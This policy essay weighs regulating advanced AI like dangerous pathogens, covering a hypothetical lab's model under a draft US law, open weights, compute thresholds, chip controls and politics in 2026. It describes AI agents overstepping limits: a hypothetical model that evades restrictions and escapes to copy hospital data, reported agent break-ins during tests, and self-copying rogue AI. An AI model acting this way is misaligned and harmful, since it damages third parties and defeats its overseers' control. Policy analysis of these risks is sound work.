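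The draft doesn't seem to require a licence to start training. But it allows CAISI to require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Suppose CAISI has made Larkfield accept a limit of four times the computing power used for its previous model. If its next training run would exceed that, Larkfield can shrink the run or ask for a higher limit, but to get one it has to explain to somebody outside the company why this would be safe. If CAISI hasn't required any limits, Larkfield can start training without doing either.

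Two months in, L5 is better at programming than anything Larkfield has released, and the engineers want to use it on the company's own security software. The draft law treats this as deployment, even though no customer is involved, so the government evaluators who work in Larkfield's offices must test the model first. They find that it looks for ways around restrictions when it can't finish a task, and that it fails a government safety standard, so the engineers have to wait. The law would do the most good here, because nobody at Larkfield thought the plan was dangerous and no rule about products would have applied.

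Next, another team wants to measure how well L5 can hack with its safeguards off. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face. It is less clear what happens in this case, because a test isn't obviously a deployment, internal or otherwise. If the final text leaves such tests out, the evaluators might learn about this one only because they are in the building. They could still invoke the power to require "meaningful human oversight", but only if CAISI had already specified what that meant for tests.

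Suppose the test goes ahead, and L5 escapes and copies data from a hospital. Larkfield didn't intend this, which might protect it from a criminal charge of hacking, but under the draft it would still be liable to the hospital. The Secretary of Commerce could also order Larkfield to halt the model if the danger seemed serious and immediate.

Larkfield then spends three months retraining L5 and asks to release it. The evaluators test it again. The Secretary can still block the release if the model seems unacceptably dangerous, but the weights would remain on Larkfield's servers, and somebody would have to keep guarding them.

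The timetable weakens these measures. The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of the others would start 18 months after the law passed. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, Larkfield would not have to let the evaluators test L5 until September 2028. If Larkfield began the training run in spring 2027, it could have trained L5, tested it with the safeguards off, sold it and replaced it by then.

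## Released models, new developers and other countries

A strict American law would still miss many of the people pessimists worry about. They may download a powerful model instead of training one, train one cheaply a few years from now, or work in a country with no such law. Each may have only a small chance of causing a disaster, but the chance that at least one does grows with their number.

### Weights that nobody can recall

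A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. In June 2026, for example, export controls temporarily cut Anthropic's customers off from its strongest models. A similar order would do little to restrict the use of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights went online on 4 November. A government could perhaps force the developer to take down the download page, but it couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

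Deletion is hard to prove even if the weights never leave the company. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) explains that training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves more copies along the way. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is a different person from the Barnett who distrusts analogies.) A developer that deleted every copy would struggle to convince a rival government that it had. Barnett also notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A regulator who watches every large data centre may therefore still not know who is running a released model.

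Changing a released model also takes relatively little computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, usually takes less than 1% of the computing used for pretraining. Somebody who could never have built the model can therefore still change which requests it refuses.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. That gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

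Open models are further behind at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI tested a newer model, GLM-5.3, and found a gap of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch announced that result in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the gap may have narrowed since.

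The best open models are roughly three months behind closed models overall, and perhaps four to seven months behind at hacking. These figures count from the day a closed model became public. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a regulator with access to those models would get more warning.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test that gives an idea of how much the delay matters. Zero Energy is a simulated computer network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking turned off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra was already tied for first place on Epoch's public index by 23 October. If open models stay six or seven months behind, anyone will be able to download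 a model that good by about May 2027 and remove whatever safeguards it has.

A seven-month delay gives a software company plenty of time to repair a flaw and a hospital enough time to replace its most vulnerable machines, but it gives a legislature very little time to act. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, and by then the open models might have caught up with GPT-6 Astra and gone well beyond it. The delay is therefore most useful to a government that already has the power to test models and warn people about what is coming.

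Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It based the attacks on repairs that had not yet reached users. A browser maker warned of this ability in advance could try to shorten the time between writing a repair and installing it on users' computers.

### Should governments forbid open weights?

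Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also prominently defends open models. Its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. None of them had to ask a company for permission. These are real benefits, but a cassava model that fits on a phone is far less capable than frontier models. A ban on publishing weights that covered only the most capable models would not affect it.

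According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Banning American companies from releasing open weights would not have changed the gap between the best open model and the frontier, because the best open model is Chinese. American and British officials can test such a model, as they did in July with Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), but they can't stop its developer from publishing it.

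Pessimists about regulation are mostly right about the release of model weights. A country can stop its own careless companies from publishing dangerous weights. This is worth doing and fairly easy to enforce, because publication is a single public act. But the country's rules can't undo a release made in another country.

### How a fixed threshold loses its grip

Even if nobody published weights, more people would become able to train a dangerous model as training got cheaper. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take

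C / rᵗ

operations after t years. With a threefold fall each year, the computing drops to 1/81 of the original after four years, because 3⁴ is 81. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, enough to reach California's threshold, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in late 2030. That is an eighth of the European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵.

The rate makes an enormous difference.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Share of the original after four years | Time for a 10²⁶ model to reach 10²⁵ |
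|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1/16 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1/81 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 1/10,000 | 1 year |
| Sixtyfold | about 1/13,000,000 | just under 7 months |

Researchers have defended rates across this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. Barnett collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached similar ability with different amounts of computing. Its median estimate is about tenfold, with individual estimates from twofold to 400-fold. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable", which seems fair.

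Small developers may gain much less from published progress than frontier developers do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes, both of which help more at larger scales, could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of text the model learns from.

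An experiment on small models fits this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's publicly known training recipe, from 2019 to 2025, with every year's public collection of text. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year. But the researchers tested these models on fairly easy questions, and a run of 10²⁶ operations is ten million times larger than theirs.

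Most published rates of efficiency improvement are probably now too low for frontier developers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) show in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a company uses more computing, so this does not measure efficiency directly, but it would be odd if none of the acceleration came from better methods. Reasonable but low-confidence guesses for late 2026 are closer to tenfold than threefold for a frontier developer, and perhaps twofold for a small one that relies on public methods.

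A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would then have even more models to check, most of them harmless. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so even an unchanged threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶.

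Whether the regulator should lower the threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous. A model that could hack into most networks in 2026 may be fairly harmless against the defences of 2030, in which case the regulator no longer needs to restrict it. But cleverer models don't make a model that can escape and copy itself safe, although they might help to catch it.

Some developers will stay under the threshold even without general progress. They can fine-tune a smaller model, enlarge an existing one, or train a small model on a larger one's answers. They can also run a model for longer on each problem, which improves its answers without more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules it surveys imposes a duty based on the computing used to run a model.

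### Chips as a point of control

Barnett thinks governance based on computing would probably become infeasible if a single home graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If a good card does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it does about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained on that card in a year after about nine and a half years if the computing needed falls threefold annually, or after four and a half if it falls tenfold. This extrapolation is too long to take literally, especially if small developers gain less from progress, but it suggests that control of computing will weaken gradually.

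For now, chips are a good target for regulation. A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and chipmaking machines. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so a country can't easily set up a rival industry in secret. The chips are also concentrated after they leave the factory. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

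Regulators keep this hold on the frontier even as costs fall, because the richest companies use the savings to build more capable models. The most capable model in any year should still need a vast data centre, which regulators can find. But over time they lose control of older abilities. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a training run of 10²⁷ operations. A developer who can afford only 10²⁴ will have to wait over six years for it if the computing needed falls threefold a year, and three years if it falls tenfold.

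Those years disappear if somebody publishes the weights, because others can then download the model instead of training their own. Open models are only months behind, so the rules on release matter far more than exactly how fast training gets cheaper.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to the uranium that governments guard to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. They want states to track shipments and inventories, stop smuggling, and check that owners dispose of obsolete chips. The comparison is useful but limited, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

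Chip tracking is also far from complete. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 100,000 chips. By Barnett's figures, that would be enough for a frontier training run if one buyer got them all. Barnett recommends making chips that work only while they report their location, selling small customers access to a data centre instead of chips, and restricting exports of chipmaking machines.

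He considers these measures a relatively easy way to prepare for a halt that governments might want later. The halt itself would be much harder. It would probably require limits on research that makes training more efficient, and officials might have to keep track of researchers and interview them about their work. Many governments that would be willing to count chips would refuse to monitor researchers, and such monitoring would become less useful as AI takes over the research.

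### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. Nearly 190 countries belong to it. But the treaty has no inspectors, only a small support office in Geneva. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, then secretly enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspicious, but they had no right to inspect. They learned how large the programme was mainly from insiders, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. Countries later spent years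 negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

Germ weapons are unusually hard to inspect for, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and fits inside an ordinary building. A frontier data centre is much easier to find, since its cooling equipment is visible to satellites, and records of chip sales give some idea of what should be inside. A country could be far more confident that its rival had no undeclared site of that size than anyone ever was about Soviet laboratories.

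It is much harder to check what the chips are doing. An inspector would have to tell a forbidden training run from the ordinary work of answering customers, and Barnett says the technology for this has to advance beyond prototypes before it could resist a determined state. Few governments would let a rival inspect their military data centres. As a last resort, a country could disconnect its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that they had no power, but it would lose everything useful the chips were doing. Barnett takes some hope from the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect weapons sites despite deep distrust. Verifying that a model has been destroyed would be harder, though. An inspector can watch workers cut up a missile, but a model can be in many places at once, so nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

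The Soviet programme is also a case of deliberate cheating. An agreement on AGI could be easier to keep than a ban on weapons, because a government that fears losing control of its own AI has some reason to hold back even when nobody is checking, much as virologists don't want to infect their own families. The agreement could still fail if a government suspects that its rival is racing ahead. Ken Alibek, who helped to run Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. It could also fail if a government thinks its own precautions are good enough and so doesn't feel it is taking a risk.

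### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

No international agreement on AI is as strict as the Biological Weapons Convention, even on paper. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that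 no written statement from the talks included this.

The incident channel may be the most useful of these. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, Chinese officials would need to find out quickly that it wasn't an attack. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in took nine days to reach the prime minister's office even in Australia, which is a US ally.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) explains that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or an app. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New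 Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. Preventing misuse is only one of the stated aims, but Chinese companies publish the best open weights, so requiring a licence that Beijing could refuse might slow their spread more than any US law. However, the simplified licensing suggests that Beijing doesn't plan to refuse many licences.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

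| Agreement or rule | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Members may not develop or keep germ weapons, but nobody inspects them |
| US–China announcement, September 2026 | Hold talks and maintain a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Nothing specific in writing on AI |
| China's draft export controls | Exporters must register for now, and will need licences if the draft becomes final |
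| Paris Call | Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk |

None of this would stop a careless developer from starting a training run. But an effective agreement would need fewer countries at first than the pessimists claim. The United States and China have together received about 82% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, so a deal between them could cover most frontier training. Other countries will matter more as costs fall.

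### The case for resilience

Public health combines containment with defences against microbes that escape or come from nature. Doctors report unusual illnesses, officials test wastewater, and vaccines limit the damage. Some researchers think AI policy should depend mainly on defences of this kind.

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as "normal technology", like electricity, which took decades to transform society. Factories got little benefit from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work, nearly forty years after the first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can change, however quickly the models improve, which would give people time to notice problems and adapt. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies,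 and that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and announced a research organisation to work on it. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what can be achieved by keeping the models from people who would misuse them. They want a broad set of defences, and consider resilience the most neglected one.

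That is a good but partial answer to the pessimist. A city with working backups is safer from every careless developer, including those in countries that have signed no agreement. The Firefox attacks are a concrete example, since quicker repairs would protect users regardless of who was running the model. Funding is also starting to arrive. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", although committing money doesn't by itself put backups in place.

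Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment and much less from development. The argument for regulating AGI like pathogens rests on nearly the opposite view. The break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests and research, before deployment, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. But the damage was small and the affected organisations recovered, which is roughly what they would predict.

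Their critics reply that some failures would leave no time to recover. If the number of computers under a rogue model's control doubles every week and defenders need three days to respond, they face about a third more infected machines than at the start. If the number doubles every six hours, they face 4,096 times as many. Even a fast response can be too late. The first COVID-19 vaccines were ready about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was remarkably quick, but by then the disease had killed well over a million people.

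The options after a severe escape are unattractive. Barnett mentions a RAND report on stopping an AI that can copy itself and find its own computers. The report considers measures such as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

Bostrom imagines a world in which physicists discover an easy way to make nuclear weapons. Emergency planning, however thorough, would save few cities if any angry person could destroy one. Nielsen calls such discoveries "recipes for ruin" and thinks nobody can be confident that they don't exist. People may see no sign of danger until they look into the relevant science, so the first careless experimenter might be as surprised as everyone else.

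But Nielsen also supports the other side by pointing out that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on the state of the world, and not only on physics. A virus that would cause a pandemic in one population may die out in another that already has the right antibodies. Similarly, software that could take over most of today's networks might fail if engineers had already repaired the flaws it relied on. Resilience built in advance can therefore reduce some catastrophes to nuisances, and delaying the release of weights by a few months gives people time to build it. Resilience would help much less against a system that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on such a system never arriving, or arriving slowly.

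## Whether governments would act in time

Licences, chip controls and stronger defences take years to set up, so governments would need to start well before anyone builds a dangerous AGI. Some AI safety researchers doubt that they will, and point to virology. Governments kept funding gain-of-function research for years after a pandemic that may have begun in a laboratory, although hardly anyone makes money from such research. They argue that if governments wouldn't restrain this research, they are unlikely to restrain a technology from which companies expect to make a fortune.

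### The argument from gain-of-function research

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied to a suggestion that an AI company could get governments to act together by showing them what AI can do. He asked how exactly this would happen "in a world which does not actually ban gain-of-function research".

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the fuller case in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). A warning shot is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. Many people in AI safety had hoped that one would prompt governments to act. In early 2021, Soares had advised people to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, and by October 2022 he thought the practice had gone badly. His argument has four premises.

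1. COVID-19 was a huge warning shot about biological risk.
2. Gain-of-function research is easy to stop, because governments pay for much of it and few people have a stake in it.
3. People who understood the danger tried to change policy and achieved almost nothing.
4. AI is much harder to stop, because enormous economic forces favour it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

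Conclusion: a warning shot from AI probably wouldn't make governments handle it well either.

The first premise doesn't depend on whether the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory, since even a natural pandemic shows how much damage an engineered one could do. But a government that thinks the virus came from an animal has less reason to restrict virologists.

Soares is right that a government can stop publicly funded research by not paying for it. He exaggerates when he says the research's only supporters are about half a dozen researchers who think it's cool. Research universities and the American Society for Microbiology have objected to broad restrictions.

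The third premise is the weakest. When Soares's readers were asked which campaigns had failed, one cited $30 billion for pandemic preparedness that was dropped from a spending bill, but that was a different cause. We can learn little about governments from their failure to act if hardly anyone pushed them to. The United States had also reacted to a much smaller warning before, when it paused funding in 2014 after laboratory accidents that apparently made nobody ill.

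The fourth premise is right about a ban, but profit may make rules short of a ban easier to impose. A virologist on a university salary may abandon a project if the paperwork takes a year, while a company that expects billions from a model can afford inspectors and will probably accept them, as drug companies do.

Soares considers two reasons for hope. One is that AI might need only modest help from governments, a view he finds hard to understand. The other is that governments listen to senior advisers, and people who worry about AI may hold those posts by 2041. He has some sympathy for this second reason, but thinks anyone who relies on it must explain why sensible voices would be so much more effective then than they were in 2021.

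A rough calculation illustrates how much a single failure should count. Suppose someone in 2019 thought it equally likely that governments usually respond to disasters or usually don't. Suppose also that responsive governments had a 70% chance of restricting this research within two years of the pandemic, and unresponsive ones had a 20% chance. After two years without a restriction, the probability that governments are responsive falls from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or 27%, which is a big drop but still a reasonable chance.

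Even if governments are unlikely to act in time, other approaches may not work better. Wentworth thinks a "pivotal act", in which one group uses powerful AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems, is far more likely to succeed than getting the major governments to agree. A commenter quoted in *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* objects that every government would treat such a group as an enemy. The group would then need an AI that could defeat their armies, and building such a system safely might be at least as hard as persuading governments.

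### Harder tasks that governments have managed

A common reply to Soares is that governments are erratic and can fail at an easy task yet succeed at a harder one. The usual example is nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more could have built them and had some reason to.

Nuclear nonproliferation is a less encouraging example than it first seems. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons and did not want other countries to have any. They also protected many of the countries that might have built bombs, and could threaten to withdraw that protection. With AGI, the leading countries would have to restrain themselves. They would also have to give up income, because each more capable model may make more money than the last until one gets out of control, while nuclear weapons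 make none.

Other successes had advantages that AI mostly lacks.

| Danger | What helped governments | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Two superpowers wanted to stop other countries and had the means | Partly, since the United States and China have most of the chips |
| Chemical weapons | Armies found them of little use against a prepared enemy | No |
| CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer | Manufacturers could switch to substitutes | Only if safer AI can do the same work |
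| The Y2K computer bug | Everyone knew the date, and owners could repair their own systems | No |

Governments find it easiest to ban things that few people want or that people can easily replace. They also find it easier to restrict a technology early, before people depend on it. European governments restricted genetically modified crops while the crops were new, but have found it much harder to give up fossil fuels, on which whole economies depend. AI is likewise becoming harder to restrict as more businesses rely on it.

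The best evidence that governments treat AI differently from virology is that the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, at some cost to American chipmakers. It never did anything on that scale about dangerous pathogens. But one of its main aims in restricting chip sales was to stay ahead of China, and a government with that aim may be reluctant to slow its own companies.

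### A disaster with a culprit

When a pandemic's origin is disputed, there is nobody obvious to punish. The pseudonymous writer lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, expects an AI disaster to be different, because people could blame a technology company, and many people already dislike such companies. The main precedent is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Nobody can show that it killed anyone, but according to lc it led to regulation so heavy that new American plants became uneconomic. After a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, lc expects a strong but possibly foolish response, like the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a new government department, bigger budgets for the intelligence agencies and a war against a country that was not responsible.

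However, American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident made things worse for an industry that, unlike AI, was already in trouble.

A commenter on the post adds that strict nuclear regulation applied to power stations, while the military kept its weapons. The equivalent for AI might be a law that stops the public from buying powerful chips while the big developers continue their work. This is quite plausible, since governments want AI for defence as well as growth.

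People may also fail to agree on the culprit. Another commenter imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts think an AI hacked the controls, and others blame human hackers, thieves or an accident. A year later the evidence points to an AI, but nobody knows which one, and the press is covering other stories. The real break-in at Hugging Face was easier to trace, but even then it was OpenAI itself that told the public whose agents were responsible. If the agents had been running on a downloaded model, there might have been nobody to admit responsibility.

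Other commenters point out that research could move abroad or continue in secret, and that weaker systems are likely to cause small disasters before a large one happens. lc concedes that regulation might delay AGI only slightly.

The post still gives good reason to expect a stronger reaction to a large disaster if investigators can trace it to one company, whereas blame for COVID-19 was never clearly assigned. There is much less reason to think that the reaction would be a good one, or that a small or confusing disaster would cause any reaction.

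### Whether anyone would recognise the warning

A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who says a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In a warning shot, the worst by definition doesn't happen, so one person can see a near miss where another sees a minor bug that engineers will soon fix.

Some people blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on a rogue AI, and others blamed it on bad governance. These explanations could justify different new rules. Someone who fears rogue AI may want to stop the training of stronger models, while someone who blames bad governance may only want the company to turn on its monitors.

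*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also argues that warnings work only on people who have prepared for them. Its author describes seeing a computer talk and realising at once that superhuman AI was coming soon, but only after spending years working out what such a sign would mean. Other warnings had no such effect because even experts disagreed about what was happening.

Governments may have more chances to prepare than people once thought. *Preparing for a warning shot* explains that early writers on AI safety often assumed everything would seem fine until shortly before humanity lost control. Slower and more uneven progress makes smaller, public failures more likely, but almost nobody is planning how to respond to one. A legislature could, for example, decide in advance that if any model copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control, similar tests must stop for 30 days.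 Officials would then have less to argue about if that happened.

A warning can also start a race. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. An American admiral dismissed it as a hunk of iron, but the public feared that the next one might carry nuclear warheads, and the space race began. An AI accident could have the same effect. If an agent broke into a well-defended network by mistake, every army would see what such agents can do.

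### What the restrictions of 2025 and 2026 change

When Soares wrote, governments had done little about gain-of-function research since the pandemic. The pandemic has now led to at least some restrictions. The United States has stopped federal funding for the most dangerous kinds of this research, a step that NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first explicit prohibition.

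The response was slow, however. The World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic in March 2020, and President Trump's order came more than five years later. The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, and they took more than a year. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as saying there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. If governments took five years to respond to the AI accidents of 2026, they would act in 2031. By then, many more developers might be able to train a model as capable as today's best.

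Governments are slow partly because careful rules take time to write. Wolinetz told senators that earlier pathogen policies were reactions to the obvious threats of their day, and that each took years of work by committees, outside experts and the public. The 2025 order was written much faster, and the suspensions that followed affected tuberculosis projects that were unlikely to start a pandemic. A hurried AI law could similarly restrict low-risk work.

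The restrictions also followed a change of government. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming COVID-19 on a laboratory leak, and less than three weeks later Trump signed the order. The new NIH director had promised tighter oversight at his confirmation hearing. This supports lc's view that governments act when they think they know whom to blame. It also supports the idea, which Soares partly accepted, that having the right people in senior posts matters, although these officials arrived in much less than 20 years. But another president could undo the policy as easily as this one introduced it.

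The US government acted quickly mainly where it already had the power. The funding pause of 2014, the order of 2025 and the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 all used control over federal money or trade, and none needed a new law. Regulating privately funded pathogen research does need one, and so far the government has only promised that a working group will look into it. Since AI companies don't depend on research grants, Congress probably matters more for AI than it did for virology.

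The restrictions should partly reverse the fall in optimism in the earlier calculation. If, after two years of inaction, responsive governments still had a 60% chance of acting by 2026 and unresponsive ones had a 30% chance, the probability that governments are responsive rises from 27% to 43%, still a little below where it started.

In the Washington Examiner, Joe Borelli takes the July 2026 policy (which he mistakenly calls an executive order) as a hopeful sign that Trump will step in when a technology's risks outweigh its benefits. He wants "speed limits" and "brakes" for AI, but admits that no Republican likes to lead on new regulation. He also thinks slowing American AI would be futile unless China slowed its own. Borelli supports the comparison with pathogens, yet he rejects a ban and sets a difficult condition even for slowing down. Soares would have predicted much the same response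 to a profitable technology.

Some people wanted a campaign against gain-of-function research partly as practice for AI bans. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* lists the advantages: campaigners would learn what works, or at least what doesn't, and a mistake would do less harm than it would with AI. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI might give one party a reputation for being against AI and push the other into defending it.

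### The politics of AI in late 2026

That split hasn't happened among American voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

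Only 31% of voters approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party on the subject, according to Labow. Opinions like these can build support for a law, but politicians can ignore them unless they also affect how people vote.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The law firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups did badly and those favouring safety did well. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much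 more likely.

Such a law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Ortutay and Sanders report that he has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Congress could also satisfy many voters with laws on electricity prices and children's chatbots, without regulating companies' internal experiments.

Unlike most virologists, the leaders of the AI industry have asked for restraint. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes nine hours on 12 September in which the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace. Axios reported another round of appeals in early December, which AIAIAI.FYI summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). These appeals weaken Soares's fourth premise, since some of the companies he expected to oppose regulation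 for economic reasons are now asking for it, at least in public.

The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry is shaping the rules to suit itself, usually by keeping competitors out. The charge is serious because if audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in sales will barely notice, while a start-up with $40 million may have to close. But the wait that Amodei proposes between models would slow the leading companies most, including his own. Congress could address much of the objection by exempting developers far from the frontier.

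*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Sacks thinks the companies should slow down by themselves and that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline them. But liability does little to restrain a company that underestimates the risk, and a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't.

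The heads of AI companies may be hurting their own cause. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with them and saw them as a political liability. A politician who distrusts these executives can still vote for regulation, perhaps more readily than one who trusts them. But Sacks's charge will be more convincing to people who already dislike the executives.

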